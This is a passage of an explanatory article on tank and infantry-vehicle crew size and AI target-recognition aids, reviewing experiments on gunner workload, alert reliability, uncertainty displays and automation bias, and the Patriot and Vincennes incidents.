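Thales is working with the British Army's Armoured Trials and Development Unit to find out how much DigitalCrew helps. Its researchers are studying how people think and respond under pressure to see where the software could relieve them. They are also asking crews how they decide whether to engage a target. Macpherson told Rozouvan in January 2026 that it was "difficult to say" how much the software reduced the burden, and that Thales wanted an objective answer.

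Thales's admission is refreshing, but it means the company still couldn't quantify one of the main reasons to buy the software more than eight years after first showing it. Neither Thales nor the British Army seems to have published a result since.

The XM30 trials should produce far more experience with two-person crews, since each company is due to send seven prototypes to a brigade at Fort Hood, according to The Vanguard USA. The Army can learn from the trials which design soldiers manage better, and whether they can manage either one, but not what a third person would have added. To learn that, it would have to run the same missions with a larger crew, which the published plans don't include.

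### What the other soldiers do all day

The experiments and models above are about fighting, which takes up a small part of a crew's time. Officers who argue for larger crews mostly talk about the work crews do when they aren't fighting.

Tibbetts reviewed an Army list of an Abrams loader's tasks. A loading machine completely eliminates one of the nine main tasks in operating the loader's own part of the tank. It eliminates none of the loader's maintenance tasks, some of which involve parts that take two or three people to lift. Three soldiers need 20 to 25 minutes to unpack, inspect and stow 40 shells for the main gun. Two would need at least half an hour, even if the work divided perfectly.

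Colonel Rich Creed, an American armour officer, made a similar case in *Why Tanks Need 4 Crew Members, Not 3* (2018). He wrote that tank crews often have to get out to guide the tank through a narrow place or talk to infantry who aren't on their radio network. During radio silence, somebody has to carry messages on foot. Replacing a track is miserable even for four people. Creed added that many crews have had to work with three because of staff shortages, so their preference for four comes from experience.

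The more crew members guard the vehicle, the fewer can sleep. Tibbetts wrote that two soldiers on watch stay more alert than one. If a crew of four keeps two people on watch at all times, each can have up to 12 hours a day off watch. With a crew of three, this falls to eight hours, and with a crew of two, neither person can sleep. A crew of two can therefore keep only one person on watch, and that person can't repair the engine at the same time.

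Tiredness matters because the work that software leaves to people is mostly judgement. In one study that Tibbetts cites, soldiers who did mental tasks continuously scored 57 per cent of their normal level in logical reasoning after 24 hours, and 26 per cent after 48. Steeb and colleagues favoured smaller crews in their 1991 study, but acknowledged that their small-tank designs hadn't directly addressed battles lasting for days.

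Casualties also weaken a small crew more. If one member of a four-person crew is wounded, the other three can still fight, and the Abrams lets the commander fire the gun without a gunner. If a two-person crew loses someone, the survivor has to drive, command and shoot. Even when nobody is hurt, commanders spend a lot of time away from their vehicles collecting orders and inspecting the ground, which would leave the other soldier to handle the radio, guard duty and repairs alone.

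Machines that replace crew members can fail too. Creed noted that a crew can load an Abrams by hand even without power to the engine or turret, but he found it hard to imagine how soldiers would work around a broken loading machine. The same worry applies to software that does a crew member's job.

Defenders of small crews have answers to some of this. Richard Simpkin, a British writer on tanks whom Tibbetts quotes, argued that crews do most of the heavy work when other people are around to help. Tibbetts replied that the Army had cut its support troops so much that crews often end up helping the mechanics. Germany considered giving each vehicle two alternating crews, and France planned a spare crew for each platoon. Tibbetts objected that extra crews save no people and that the vehicles needed to carry them while they rest would give the enemy more targets.

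Software can also help with guard duty, because cameras and alerts work without rest. Tibbetts accepted that technology would help with most of the loader's security tasks, though someone would still have to do them. Many armies have used three-person tanks for decades, so the fourth soldier clearly isn't indispensable. Tibbetts makes a stronger point when he argues that an army that removes the fourth soldier should count the work that remains. He cites a 1985 estimate that a three-person version of a planned light tank would cost $100 million more over twenty years than the four-person version.

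The argument is weaker for the XM30 than for a tank, because the XM30 will carry six infantry soldiers who can help guard it and change its tracks. But they will often be away fighting on foot. Tibbetts also warned that infantry usually have their own area to guard, and can't be expected to cover the crew's area too so the crew can sleep.

### Drones use up the time that software saves

New equipment can add work, as an Army exercise showed as early as April 1994. Digital systems for sharing information gave platoon and company leaders nearly 30 per cent more time for planning, but tank commanders said they felt overloaded. Tibbetts reports that some solved the problem by having the loader act as commander while they operated the new system, which they could do because their crews had a fourth person.

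Drones are now creating a similar problem. General Dynamics has developed PERCH, a launcher that lets crews of the Abrams tank and the Stryker, a wheeled armoured vehicle, fire loitering munitions without opening a hatch. Loitering munitions are small drones that can circle over an area before diving onto a target. Military Times' *General Dynamics showcases Wolf XM30, new counter-drone systems at AUSA* (2026) reports that soldiers at Fort Hood are testing PERCH, and that their comments on an earlier version led the company to change how it works with the tank's loader display. The M1E3 won't have a loader, so if it gets a similar weapon, one of the three remaining crew members will have to operate it.

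The XM30's crew of two may have even more to do. The Vanguard USA reports that the Wolf is due to carry the same kind of munition as PERCH, and the Lynx a version of Raytheon's Coyote drone. An Army spokesman told Popular Science in 2023 that the software planned for the XM30 is meant to ease the crew's mental burden. But some of the attention it frees will go to the new weapon.

Suppose that target recognition saves the commander-gunner 20 minutes of searching in an hour, and that watching a drone's video takes 15. That is a net saving of five minutes. But the drone is likely to need attention just when it finds an enemy, which is also when the radio is busiest and the vehicle may be in danger. Time saved earlier in the hour doesn't help the crew then. This peak in workload would show up in a model that adds up tasks moment by moment, but not in an average over the mission.

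Operating robotic vehicles takes more people still. After tests at Fort Irwin, Army leaders expected to need one control vehicle for every two robots, with a crew of five made up of a driver and two pairs of operators. In July 2024, soldiers tried to run four robots from two control vehicles on reconnaissance missions and found they needed a third, according to Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required to maneuver Army’s early Robotic Combat Vehicles*. The Army didn't say how many soldiers the third vehicle carried, but if it also carried five, the four robots took 15 people instead of ten.

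Better automation could reduce the number of people needed to operate each robot, since the Army expects only its early robots to depend so much on remote control. Some soldiers at Fort Hood in 2022 also thought that sending a robot on a dangerous mission would free people for other work. Using a robot to check a wood for the enemy may well save lives, because a crew doesn't have to risk driving into an ambush. But as long as each robot takes two people to operate, the XM30's driver and commander can't do it on top of their own jobs.

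## How do wrong alerts affect a gunner, and can the display help?

Twenty years ago, the U.S. Army was already worrying about giving a crew member a second job. Its planned Future Combat System included a tank with a crew of three and a robotic vehicle for each platoon, but nobody whose main job was to operate the robot. The gunner seemed the best choice because, in a workload model, he was overloaded less often than the commander or driver. But in some runs the simulated gunner stopped searching for targets to deal with the robot, which could get a real crew killed.

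Researchers at the Army Research Laboratory ran three simulator experiments with people. They first tested a gunner without alerts, then added perfect alerts, and finally tried aids that were wrong 40 per cent of the time.

### A gunner who also runs a robot

Participants sat at two screens. One showed the view from a tank that drove itself along a set route, and they used a joystick to turn this view, zoom in and fire. On the other screen, they watched the robot's video, supervised the robot while it drove itself, or drove it by remote control, depending on the run. Meanwhile, a recorded voice asked them questions to imitate conversation with the rest of the crew.

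Joyner (2006) reported in *The Effects On Operator Performance And Workload* that participants found an average of 13.6 targets around the tank when they had no robot to look after. When they also had to drive a robot, they found an average of 9.3, almost a third fewer.

People supervising the self-driving robot also found fewer targets through its camera when they were the gunner as well. They found 68 per cent, compared with 80 per cent when supervising the robot was their only job, according to *Robotic Control In A Multi-Task Environment* (Joyner, Chen and McCauley-Bell, 2006). They rated gunnery combined with remote driving as the most demanding, but even a self-driving robot takes a good deal of attention to supervise.

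### When every alert is right

Jessie Chen's *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks* describes the next experiment, in which twenty college students had help from simulated AiTR. They wore a belt with eight small vibrating motors that indicated the direction of an enemy. A buzz at the spine meant the enemy was behind them, and the buzz moved around the waist as they turned the view. In some runs a symbol on the gunner's screen showed the same direction, and in others they had no alerts.

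Each run lasted about 15 minutes, with ten armed enemy soldiers and ten unarmed civilians along the route. The students had to shoot the soldiers and report the civilians aloud. The alerts were perfectly reliable but covered only the soldiers. They gave just a rough direction, so the students still had to find and identify each person.

With the alerts, students found significantly more of the enemies, over 84 per cent. They also did better at finding targets while driving the robot and at answering the questions, and they rated the work as less demanding. The alerts let them concentrate on the robot until the belt buzzed, instead of having to keep looking around the tank in case an enemy appeared.

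The alerts helped the students find soldiers, but they noticed fewer civilians with alerts (28 per cent) than without them (45 per cent). Chen treats this number as a rough measure of how much the students looked at the gunner's screen, since they could find civilians only by searching for themselves.

This happened even though the aid made no mistakes, and it was a fairly sensible response to the task, because an enemy could harm the tank and a civilian couldn't. Outside a simulator it is much more worrying. A gunner who turns towards a buzz and fires at a soldier may never have seen the farmer standing behind the soldier. The gunner may also miss anything else the software isn't designed to detect, such as friendly infantry or a damaged bridge.

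### Two aids that are right 60 per cent of the time

In the third experiment, reported in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, Chen and Terrence (2008) gave 24 students aged 18 to 34 much less accurate alerts. The alerts were right only 60 per cent of the time. The researchers chose this low rate to make any effects easier to see, and they told the students that the alerts were unreliable.

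Each run had ten occasions when an enemy was present and ten when none was. Twelve students had a false-alarm-prone aid, which gave an alert for all ten enemies and eight more when no enemy was present. The other twelve had a miss-prone aid, which gave no false alarms but alerted them to only two of the ten enemies. Both aids were right on 12 of the 20 occasions.

Researchers use two terms to describe how people respond to such mistakes. Compliance means acting when the aid gives an alert, as when a gunner searches the edge of the wood after every buzz. Reliance means relaxing when the aid gives no alert, as when a gunner watches the robot's video for as long as the belt stays still.

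The simplest theory, which Chen takes from Meyer, is that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. False alarms should then mainly hurt the search for enemies, because the gunner stops responding to the buzz, while misses should mainly hurt the gunner's other tasks, because the gunner has to keep checking the picture. But Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found in 2007 that false alarms reduced reliance as well, perhaps because people who hear too many of them stop trusting the aid altogether.

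Chen and Terrence suspected that the disagreement came from differences between people. They gave their students a questionnaire about attention control, with statements such as "I can quickly switch from one task to another", and split the students into a low-scoring and a high-scoring half. The table shows the average percentage of enemies that each group found.

| Attention control | Robot task | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
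|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Watching video | 82 | 60 |
| Low | Supervising | 66 | 49 |
| Low | Remote driving | 72 | 40 |
| High | Watching video | 74 | 62 |
| High | Supervising | 47 | 60 |
| High | Remote driving | 59 | 64 |

Students with low attention control did much better with the false-alarm-prone aid. Averaged over the three robot tasks, they found 73 per cent of the enemies with it and 50 per cent with the miss-prone aid. They evidently followed the alerts, which worked well when the aid pointed to every enemy. With the miss-prone aid, they did worst while driving the robot, when they had the least attention to spare.

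Chen and Terrence concluded that these students relied too much on the miss-prone aid. That is plausible, but the students may instead have been bad at searching while doing another task, and so would have overlooked enemies whether or not they expected an alert. The experiment had no runs without alerts, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Students with high attention control found 60 per cent of the enemies with the false-alarm-prone aid and 62 per cent with the miss-prone one. The 60 per cent is more surprising because that aid pointed to every enemy, so the students must have ignored, or failed to follow up, about four in ten of the correct alerts. With the miss-prone aid, they found at least four enemies per run without help, so they weren't waiting for the belt to alert them.

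The 2008 report says in summary that false alarms are worse for people who control their attention well and misses are worse for people who don't. Chen's later account is more cautious about the results for enemy targets, where it says people with good attention control did about equally well with either aid. The contrast is clearer in the robot task, where that group did better with the miss-prone aid and people with poorer attention control did better with the aid prone to false alarms.

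The evidence is weaker for the civilians. The report describes a significant difference in how the groups responded to the two aids, but the test value it gives is 3.6, and a comparison of this size normally needs about 4.5 to be significant.

Misses also hurt the students' performance outside the gunner's task. When they drove the robot, they found 64 per cent of its targets with the miss-prone aid and 77 per cent with the false-alarm-prone one. This fits the theory that misses force people to keep checking. But the gap didn't appear when they supervised the robot or watched its video, so the extra checking may interfere with the other task only when that task is hard.

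Each average in the table comes from only five to seven students. One student in the low group found every enemy in all three runs with the false-alarm-prone aid, and without that student the group's average falls from 73 to 66 per cent. Spatial ability doesn't explain the pattern, however. Students with good spatial ability were better gunners overall, but most members of the two groups that did worse had good spatial ability.

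If the pattern is real, no alert threshold suits every gunner. An army could let gunners choose their own thresholds, but it would have to watch how they perform instead of asking them, because the two halves reported about the same trust in the aid though they seem to have used it very differently.

### Is an aid below 70 per cent worse than none?

In a 2005 review that Chen and Terrence quote, Wickens and Dixon combined results from earlier experiments and estimated that an aid less than about 70 per cent reliable was worse than no aid. People also tended to ignore alerts from aids that unreliable.

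Such a limit is a poor guide to a gunner's aid, though designers would find it convenient. Wickens's group mostly studied people who monitored the displays of simulated drones, including for system failures. A failure usually produces a definite sign on an instrument, whereas a gunner has to search the ground to find out whether a warm shape at the edge of a wood is a tank, a barn roof or a friendly vehicle.

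A single reliability figure also doesn't show what kind of mistakes the aid makes. Both aids in the 2008 experiment scored 60 per cent, but one pointed to every enemy and the other to a fifth of them. The figure depends on how common targets are, too, because software that never gives an alert can score far above the limit when targets are rare.

An aid's value also depends on how well the gunner would do alone. Suppose a gunner who is also driving a robot finds four enemies out of ten. An aid that points to seven could easily help, even with plenty of false alarms. A gunner with nothing else to do might find nine, and the same aid would mostly be a distraction. The limit should therefore depend on the gunner's workload, as well as on the consequences of a wasted look and of a missed tank.

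The 2008 experiment didn't test the estimate, since everyone had an aid. In runs where students supervised or drove the robot, they noticed 44 per cent of the civilians with the miss-prone aid and 38 per cent with the false-alarm-prone one. In the earlier reliable-alert experiment, students noticed 45 per cent with no alerts and 28 per cent with perfect ones. These were different people, so the comparison is loose, but a bad aid may at least have kept them looking around, though that would be a poor reason to recommend one.

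A buyer would learn more from separate miss and false-alarm rates, measured in realistic conditions, and from a comparison of the same gunners' performance with and without the aid.

The Army Research Laboratory's results for wrong alerts come from students using a simulated aid, so they may not hold for trained gunners using a working classifier. Trained gunners might search more methodically, or follow an alert more readily because their unit has told them to use the system. A working classifier makes mistakes in patterns. It may mark the same barn every time the tank passes, and miss vehicles whenever smoke obscures the picture. Gunners could learn to expect these mistakes over several weeks, whereas the students had only three 15-minute runs, with errors that researchers had planned.

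Enemies also appeared far more often than they would on most days of a war. A gunner on a quiet night might get nothing but false alarms for hours, and would probably comply with them less than the students did. No public results from the ATLAS trials or Thales's work with British crews seem to show how soldiers respond.

### Vibration or a mark on the screen?

Vibration alerts are attractive because a gunner's eyes are already busy. Savick, Elliott and colleagues tested them in *The Effect of Audio and Tactile Cues on Soldier Decision Making* (2008) with ten soldiers from Fort Knox, Kentucky, who searched for enemies and fired at them in a commercial war game. From time to time, the soldiers also had to turn to a map on another screen to direct one of three robots.

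With visual cues, the soldiers took an average of 6.5 seconds to reply to the robot. They took 5.5 seconds when a belt also vibrated on the side that matched the correct direction. A voice that seemed to come from that direction didn't help, as they took 6.6 seconds with it. They chose the right direction about 95 per cent of the time in all three conditions.

Some of the second they saved may have come from the extra information, since the belt gave them the answer, while with visual cues alone they had to work it out from the map. But the voice also gave them the answer, and they were no faster with it. Savick and colleagues suggest that people differ in how well they can locate such sounds and often confuse front and rear.

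The soldiers were responding to robots rather than targets, and the report gives no gunnery scores. It cites Glumm, Kehring and White (2007), whose experiment was closer to the gunner's job. When they added directional sound and vibration to a visual cue, participants slewed faster, fired the first shot sooner and hit more often. This is good evidence for combining cues to different senses, but it can't show how much of the gain came from vibration.

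Alerts can draw a gunner's attention away from everything else. Chen's students noticed the fewest civilians when they had only the belt. They noticed more when they also had the screen symbol, but still fewer than with no alerts. The symbol may have helped because it was in the corner of the gunner's screen, so anyone who checked it was also looking towards the scene.

In the reliable-alert experiment, 65 per cent of the students relied mainly on the belt and 15 per cent on the symbol. When the alerts were unreliable, 41 per cent relied mainly on the belt and 36 per cent on the symbol. Students with better spatial ability tended to prefer the belt.

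A belt with eight motors also can't point very precisely. Each motor covers 45 degrees, which at a range of two kilometres is an arc about 1.6 kilometres long. A gunner could spend a long time searching that much woodland after a false alarm. Vibration therefore seems best for calling the gunner back from another screen, with a box on the picture to show where to look. This use still needs testing in a moving vehicle, because the simulators were stationary and a tank on rough ground shakes its crew constantly. Savick and colleagues mention that surrounding vibration could mask the signal.

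### Showing how sure the software is

A gunner might treat a doubtful alert more carefully if the display showed that it was uncertain. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) tested this with 36 soldiers in virtual reality and analysed the results from 29 of them. The study did not involve a vehicle, but the soldiers' decision was similar to a gunner's.

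In each trial a uniformed figure walked towards the soldier along a city street, starting 50 or 75 metres away. The soldier had to judge from the camouflage pattern whether the figure was a friend or an enemy. To make this harder, the researchers blended the two patterns, sometimes almost half and half. The soldier also had to watch the windows for a civilian.

A simulated aid drew a box around the figure. In some runs, a bar or a row of ten dots above the box showed how likely the figure was to be an enemy. Eight filled dots meant roughly 80 per cent. The researchers used dots because many people understand "eight out of ten" better than a percentage. The display could change ten times a second, and its estimate grew steadier and more accurate as the figure approached. A jumpy row of dots was meant to make the software's uncertainty obvious even to someone who knew no statistics.

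Gardony and colleagues found little evidence for their prediction that soldiers would make fewer mistakes with the bar or the dots. Distance and camouflage mattered much more. Soldiers misjudged 40 per cent of the figures that started far away and 30 per cent of those that started nearer.

The displays may, however, have changed which mistakes the soldiers made. With only a box, they were cautious about calling anyone an enemy. When the figure started far away in an unblended uniform, about 18 per cent of their "enemy" judgements were wrong, compared with 38 per cent of their "friend" judgements. With the dots, 33 per cent of "enemy" judgements and 37 per cent of "friend" judgements were wrong, so most of the caution had gone. The researchers think that soldiers trusted the software more when they couldn't see well.

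If these estimates are right, a display designed to convey doubt made soldiers more likely to mistake a friend for an enemy. But the estimates are imprecise. The plausible ranges, 6 to 34 per cent with the box and 20 to 47 per cent with the dots, overlap enough that the real difference could be small.

The experiment also doesn't show how much the dots slow people down, because a programming error delayed the distant figures by about a second and spoiled the response times. Anything added to a box takes up space on the picture and needs at least a glance.

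Showing uncertainty may still help reduce attentional tunnelling, the tendency to concentrate on what the software has marked and neglect the rest. Gardony and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Cunningham and others that found this effect. Chen's students had this problem with the civilians, so her experiment would be worth repeating with a display that shows uncertainty. The software's confidence scores would have to be calibrated first, because otherwise the dots would make inaccurate scores look precise to the gunner.

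### Changing the colour or the number of boxes

Paul Scharre suggests using yellow markings instead of red, which would take almost no effort. He thinks red encourages a gunner to fire, while yellow encourages a second look. Military maps lend his view some support, since they conventionally use red for hostile units and yellow for unknown ones. A red box therefore suggests that somebody has already decided the object is hostile, when the software has only recognised a shape.

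The experiments described here don't test this argument, though. The visual alert in the Army Research Laboratory's simulator was a red dot, and the researchers never compared it with another colour. They also counted how many people the students found, not how many they wrongly shot.

A test would be easy to run. All the gunners would see the same pictures with the same mistaken alerts, but half the gunners would see the alerts in red and half in yellow. The researchers would count wrong shots and time the right ones. Both groups should have the same training, so that only the colour differs. If yellow works as Scharre expects, it will probably slow gunners down a little when the target really is an enemy. After a few weeks, they might also start treating yellow as they used to treat red.

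Colour could also show degrees of uncertainty. In research that Gardony and colleagues cite, people rated fuzziness the most intuitive visual sign of uncertainty, but a fuzzy box is also harder to see.

Another remedy for too many false alarms is to draw fewer boxes. The 2008 experiment is a crude test of this, because the false-alarm-prone aid gave 18 alerts per run and the miss-prone aid gave two. Across all students and robot tasks, those with 18 alerts found 66 per cent of the enemies and 36 per cent of the civilians, compared with 55 and 49 per cent for those with two. Neither difference was statistically significant, but they suggest a trade-off between finding enemies and noticing civilians.

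Limiting the display to two alerts would be too strict, but it could hide only the least certain boxes, or show the three most urgent and hold back the rest. This depends on software that ranks threats well, and threat ranking is still one of the least developed parts of these systems. The gunner would also need an easy way to bring the hidden boxes back.

The opposite approach is to mark everybody, so that the gunner doesn't overlook civilians. In *Operator Workload and Heart-Rate Variability During a Simulated Reconnaissance Mission*, Chen, Drexler and colleagues tested something like this with 64 students, some of them West Point cadets. The students operated a robot that stopped at four checkpoints. In half the missions, an aid scanned the area and listed all the targets, friendly and enemy.

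Overall, the list made no significant difference to how many targets the students identified. It seemed to help those who also had to listen for their call sign on the radio. They averaged about 90 per cent with the list and 82 without it, while the others did about equally well either way, at 86 and 89 per cent. This suggests that a complete list is most useful to someone who is already busy, as a tank gunner often is. But the students were looking through a robot's camera at a few chosen places. A gunner passing through a village could have a screen full of boxes, and the one around a missile team would look much like the others.

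### Explanations and a compulsory look

Software could also give a reason for each alert, such as "long gun barrel, hot engine". This might help a gunner reject a mistake quickly. If the software flagged a barn, for example, the gunner could see that it had no gun barrel. None of the experiments above tested this. The closest was a general warning in 2008, when the researchers told the students that the alerts were unreliable. Students with low attention control still did badly with the miss-prone aid, so a general warning alone probably isn't enough.

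Chen and Terrence recommend teaching operators what the system can and can't do. Most of this training can happen before a battle, when it takes no time away from fighting. But reading a reason attached to each alert would draw the gunner's attention from the radio and everything else they have to follow. Ten words take about two and a half seconds to read, so reading a reason for each of 68 alerts would take nearly three minutes.

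The reasons given for a label can also mislead. For an inflatable tank with a heater inside, the software would give the reason as "hot engine", and the gunner might find this more convincing than the label alone. Pictures may work better than words. For instance, the software could highlight the part of the image that led to the label, and a gunner who saw a chimney highlighted would know at once that something was wrong.

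The strictest remedy is to make the gunner look through the sight before the firing switch works. An eye tracker could check this. Gardony and colleagues used one to discard trials in which the soldier hadn't looked at the figure within the first five seconds, which were fewer than one in a thousand. Yet soldiers who had looked at the figure still misjudged it 27 per cent of the time, even when it wore an unblended uniform. A compulsory look would stop a gunner from firing at something unseen, but the gunner could still misjudge the target.

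The requirement would apply only to objects the gunner wanted to shoot, so false alarms the gunner had already rejected would take no extra time. But in a duel with another tank, a compulsory three seconds could be fatal. An emergency override would deal with this, but tired gunners might start using it for every shot, so the army would have to record how often they used it.

The software could turn only the sight at first and leave the gun where it is until the gunner has looked, which might be better than the ATLAS prototype's arrangement. A mistaken alert would then point a camera instead of a gun at the farmer. But the turret would start turning later, which could add a couple of seconds to every justified shot.

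## Do crews trust the software too much or too little?

A gunner who looks through the sight before firing can still trust the software too much or too little. The gunner might fire at a barn roof that the software has marked as a target, or dismiss a correctly marked tank after the software has wrongly marked barns all morning.

Trusting the software too much is known as automation bias. Researchers call the opposite mistake algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer one's own judgement even when the evidence favours the machine. The same crew can make both mistakes, for instance by believing every box the software draws on open ground and ignoring every box in a village, so its average level of trust is a poor predictor of how well it will do.

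### Does the person who approves still check?

Many people expect too much trust to be the bigger problem. Someone who only approves suggestions at the end will find that most checks take time and change nothing. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* calls the result "accept-and-forget thinking", in which people who get quick answers from a machine assume it has already checked them.

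Carefully checking the software's suggestions also can't reveal the targets it has left out. War on the Rocks (2026) warns that a commander who sees only the "best" target never considers the ones the software filtered out earlier.

The usual reply is that crews remain responsible for what they shoot, train for the job and can switch the aid off. This is partly right, since a soldier who will have to answer for a mistake has a reason to look twice. But an off switch is less useful to a crew of two that can't search properly without the software, or to a crew whose unit has told it to leave it on.

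The people above the crew also decide how many mistakes to accept. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think early reports that Israeli staff approved names from the Lavender system within seconds were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of the system reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. If so, more careful operators would have solved only part of the problem.

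### Changing a decision on a robot's word

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 135 people at a university played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, four marked as enemies and four as civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. The participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

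When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent. In a second experiment, 423 online participants changed 67.3 per cent of their answers, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. Changing was usually a mistake because the robot disagreed at random with people who were usually right. In the first experiment, about 72 per cent of initial answers were correct, so the robot was right in only about 28 per cent of the disagreements.

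The robot's introduction had warned people that it could make mistakes. Its appearance also made little difference. People still changed 65.1 per cent of their answers when the robot was a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box, the version most like a vehicle's display.

However, the participants were answering from memory about a picture they had seen for less than a second. Those who changed their answer had rated their confidence at about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept it. They never learned which answers were right, so they had no good way to tell that the robot was guessing. Deferring to a robot that seems competent is fairly reasonable in that position.

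A gunner can usually look again, and over several weeks can learn which boxes tend to mark barns. Holbrook and colleagues say they didn't intend the task to model how the military identifies targets. The experiment is most relevant when the gunner can't check, such as when smoke covers the wood just after the box appears.

Participants were less willing to change their answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian". Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may therefore resist wrong advice to harm someone more than wrong advice to hold back. This could protect civilians whom the software mislabels as enemies, but a crew might too easily believe software that labels an enemy as harmless.

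### Identifying aircraft with good and bad advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a much larger group of about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as tail shape. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave a right or wrong answer at random, and participants could change their own answers.

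Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers across all rounds with advice, including those where the adviser agreed with them. Random advice should disagree about half the time, so they probably changed closer to 45 per cent of their answers when the adviser disagreed. The 23 per cent figure therefore probably overstates the improvement over the drone experiment.

People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. The estimated chance was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate how much they know. The differences are modest, though, and changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, because half of the advice was right.

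In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the cadets changed to a wrong answer in an estimated 8.3 per cent of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 18.2 per cent for the civilians. The plausible ranges, 4.4 to 12.1 per cent and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent, don't overlap.

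The cadets' training may explain the difference, but so may other things. The cadets were already much better at the task, getting 77 per cent right in untimed practice, while the civilians got 52 per cent, little better than chance. The estimates adjust for this, but the civilians also took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the result suggests training against automation bias "could be effective", and it does not support a much stronger claim.

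The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. This is close to calibrated trust, and it suggests that an army should tell its gunners how it tested their software.

Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, at about 44 per cent of trials for the cadets and 45 per cent for the civilians. These figures seem to include people who kept their answer because the AI had agreed with it. The cadets had 516 relevant trials, about half of which should have had correct advice, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 as aversion. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets rejected correct advice almost nine times out of ten. Most of them much more likely already had the right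 answer and saw no reason to change it.

The drone and aircraft experiments also differ from a vehicle in that participants gave their own answer before they got any advice, whereas a gunner sees the software's box first. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, which describes an experiment on judging defendants' guilt, starts from the hypothesis that people who judge first are less likely to follow a wrong machine. If that is true, gunners may defer to the software more than these experiments suggest. The aircraft test also couldn't measure what people overlook when the software gives no alert.

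### Israeli soldiers preferred human advice

*Black Box Warfare*, a study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, ran two experiments with a replica of a real AI targeting aid. According to the abstract that Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI for Military Support*, the study found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Many critics expect personnel to trust such tools too much.

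*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports a study that Shereshevsky ran with two colleagues. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software rather than a human officer. Giving them more detailed information closed the gap. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

This is good evidence against assuming that soldiers will approve whatever a machine suggests. But a difference in approval doesn't show how well they catch mistakes. For example, soldiers who approved 80 per cent of the human officers' targets and 70 per cent of the software's would be warier of the software but could still approve most of its wrong targets. The extra information might also have made them more willing to approve bad strikes as well as good ones. Shereshevsky says the study has clear limitations and calls for caution.

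The participants were also judging planned strikes from intelligence and were not under fire. A gunner who dismisses an alert about a real tank may be killed seconds later, so gunners have a stronger reason to believe an alert, although they also get a much better view of the object.

### The Patriot and the Vincennes

The best-known military example of crews trusting software too much involves the Patriot, an American air defence missile system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado, killing both men on board, and then a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

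Horowitz and Kahn write that failures in the system's automated tracking and its equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones helped cause the accidents. An error in an automated aid set off the events, and the organisation's habit of defaulting to automatic settings made the accidents more likely. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the system had mistaken the aircraft for a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training hadn't focused on recognising false alarms.

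The soldiers operating the system trusted it too much, but the Army had largely taught them to. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if standard procedures tell soldiers to trust AI more than its accuracy justifies, the fault lies with the senior people who wrote those procedures.

A Patriot crew is worse off than a gunner in one respect, because it sees a symbol on a radar display instead of a picture of the object. But the pressure is similar, since the Patriot crew believed a missile was coming towards them, and a tank crew looking at a boxed shape may believe a gun is pointing at them.

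People often cite the USS Vincennes as a case of too little trust. In 1988 the American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Parrish, Corns and Schreiner (2025), in *Analyzing Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) of Armored Vehicles*, also blame distrust and say the shootdown might not have happened if the system had been in fully automatic mode.

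The Navy's own investigation gives a slightly different account, in which Aegis supplied accurate data and frightened people misread it. A crew can misread data from software they trust completely, so misreading isn't the same as distrust. Even so, the Vincennes case is strong evidence against the view that keeping a person in charge is enough to prevent such mistakes.

### Low trust at Fort Carson

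The soldiers who tried the U.S. Army's modified Bradleys and robotic vehicles at Fort Carson in 2020 didn't trust their equipment much. Brewer and colleagues asked them to rate their trust in the systems that helped them see around the vehicle, such as the all-round cameras, from 0 to 100. Average trust was 52 among the operators of the modified Bradleys and 43 among their gunners. It was 51 among the robots' gunners but only 26 among the soldiers who drove the robots.

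Soldiers rated the robots themselves even lower. On a scale from 1 to 7, the robots' drivers gave them 1.6 for trustworthiness and 1.4 for autonomous capability, while their gunners gave them 3.5 and 2.0.

These scores are low, but they may have been appropriate, because the displays had technical faults and the robots could drive themselves only slowly, for safety reasons. A soldier who doesn't trust a faulty system has calibrated trust. To show that the soldiers were too suspicious, the researchers would have had to compare the ratings with how often each system worked.

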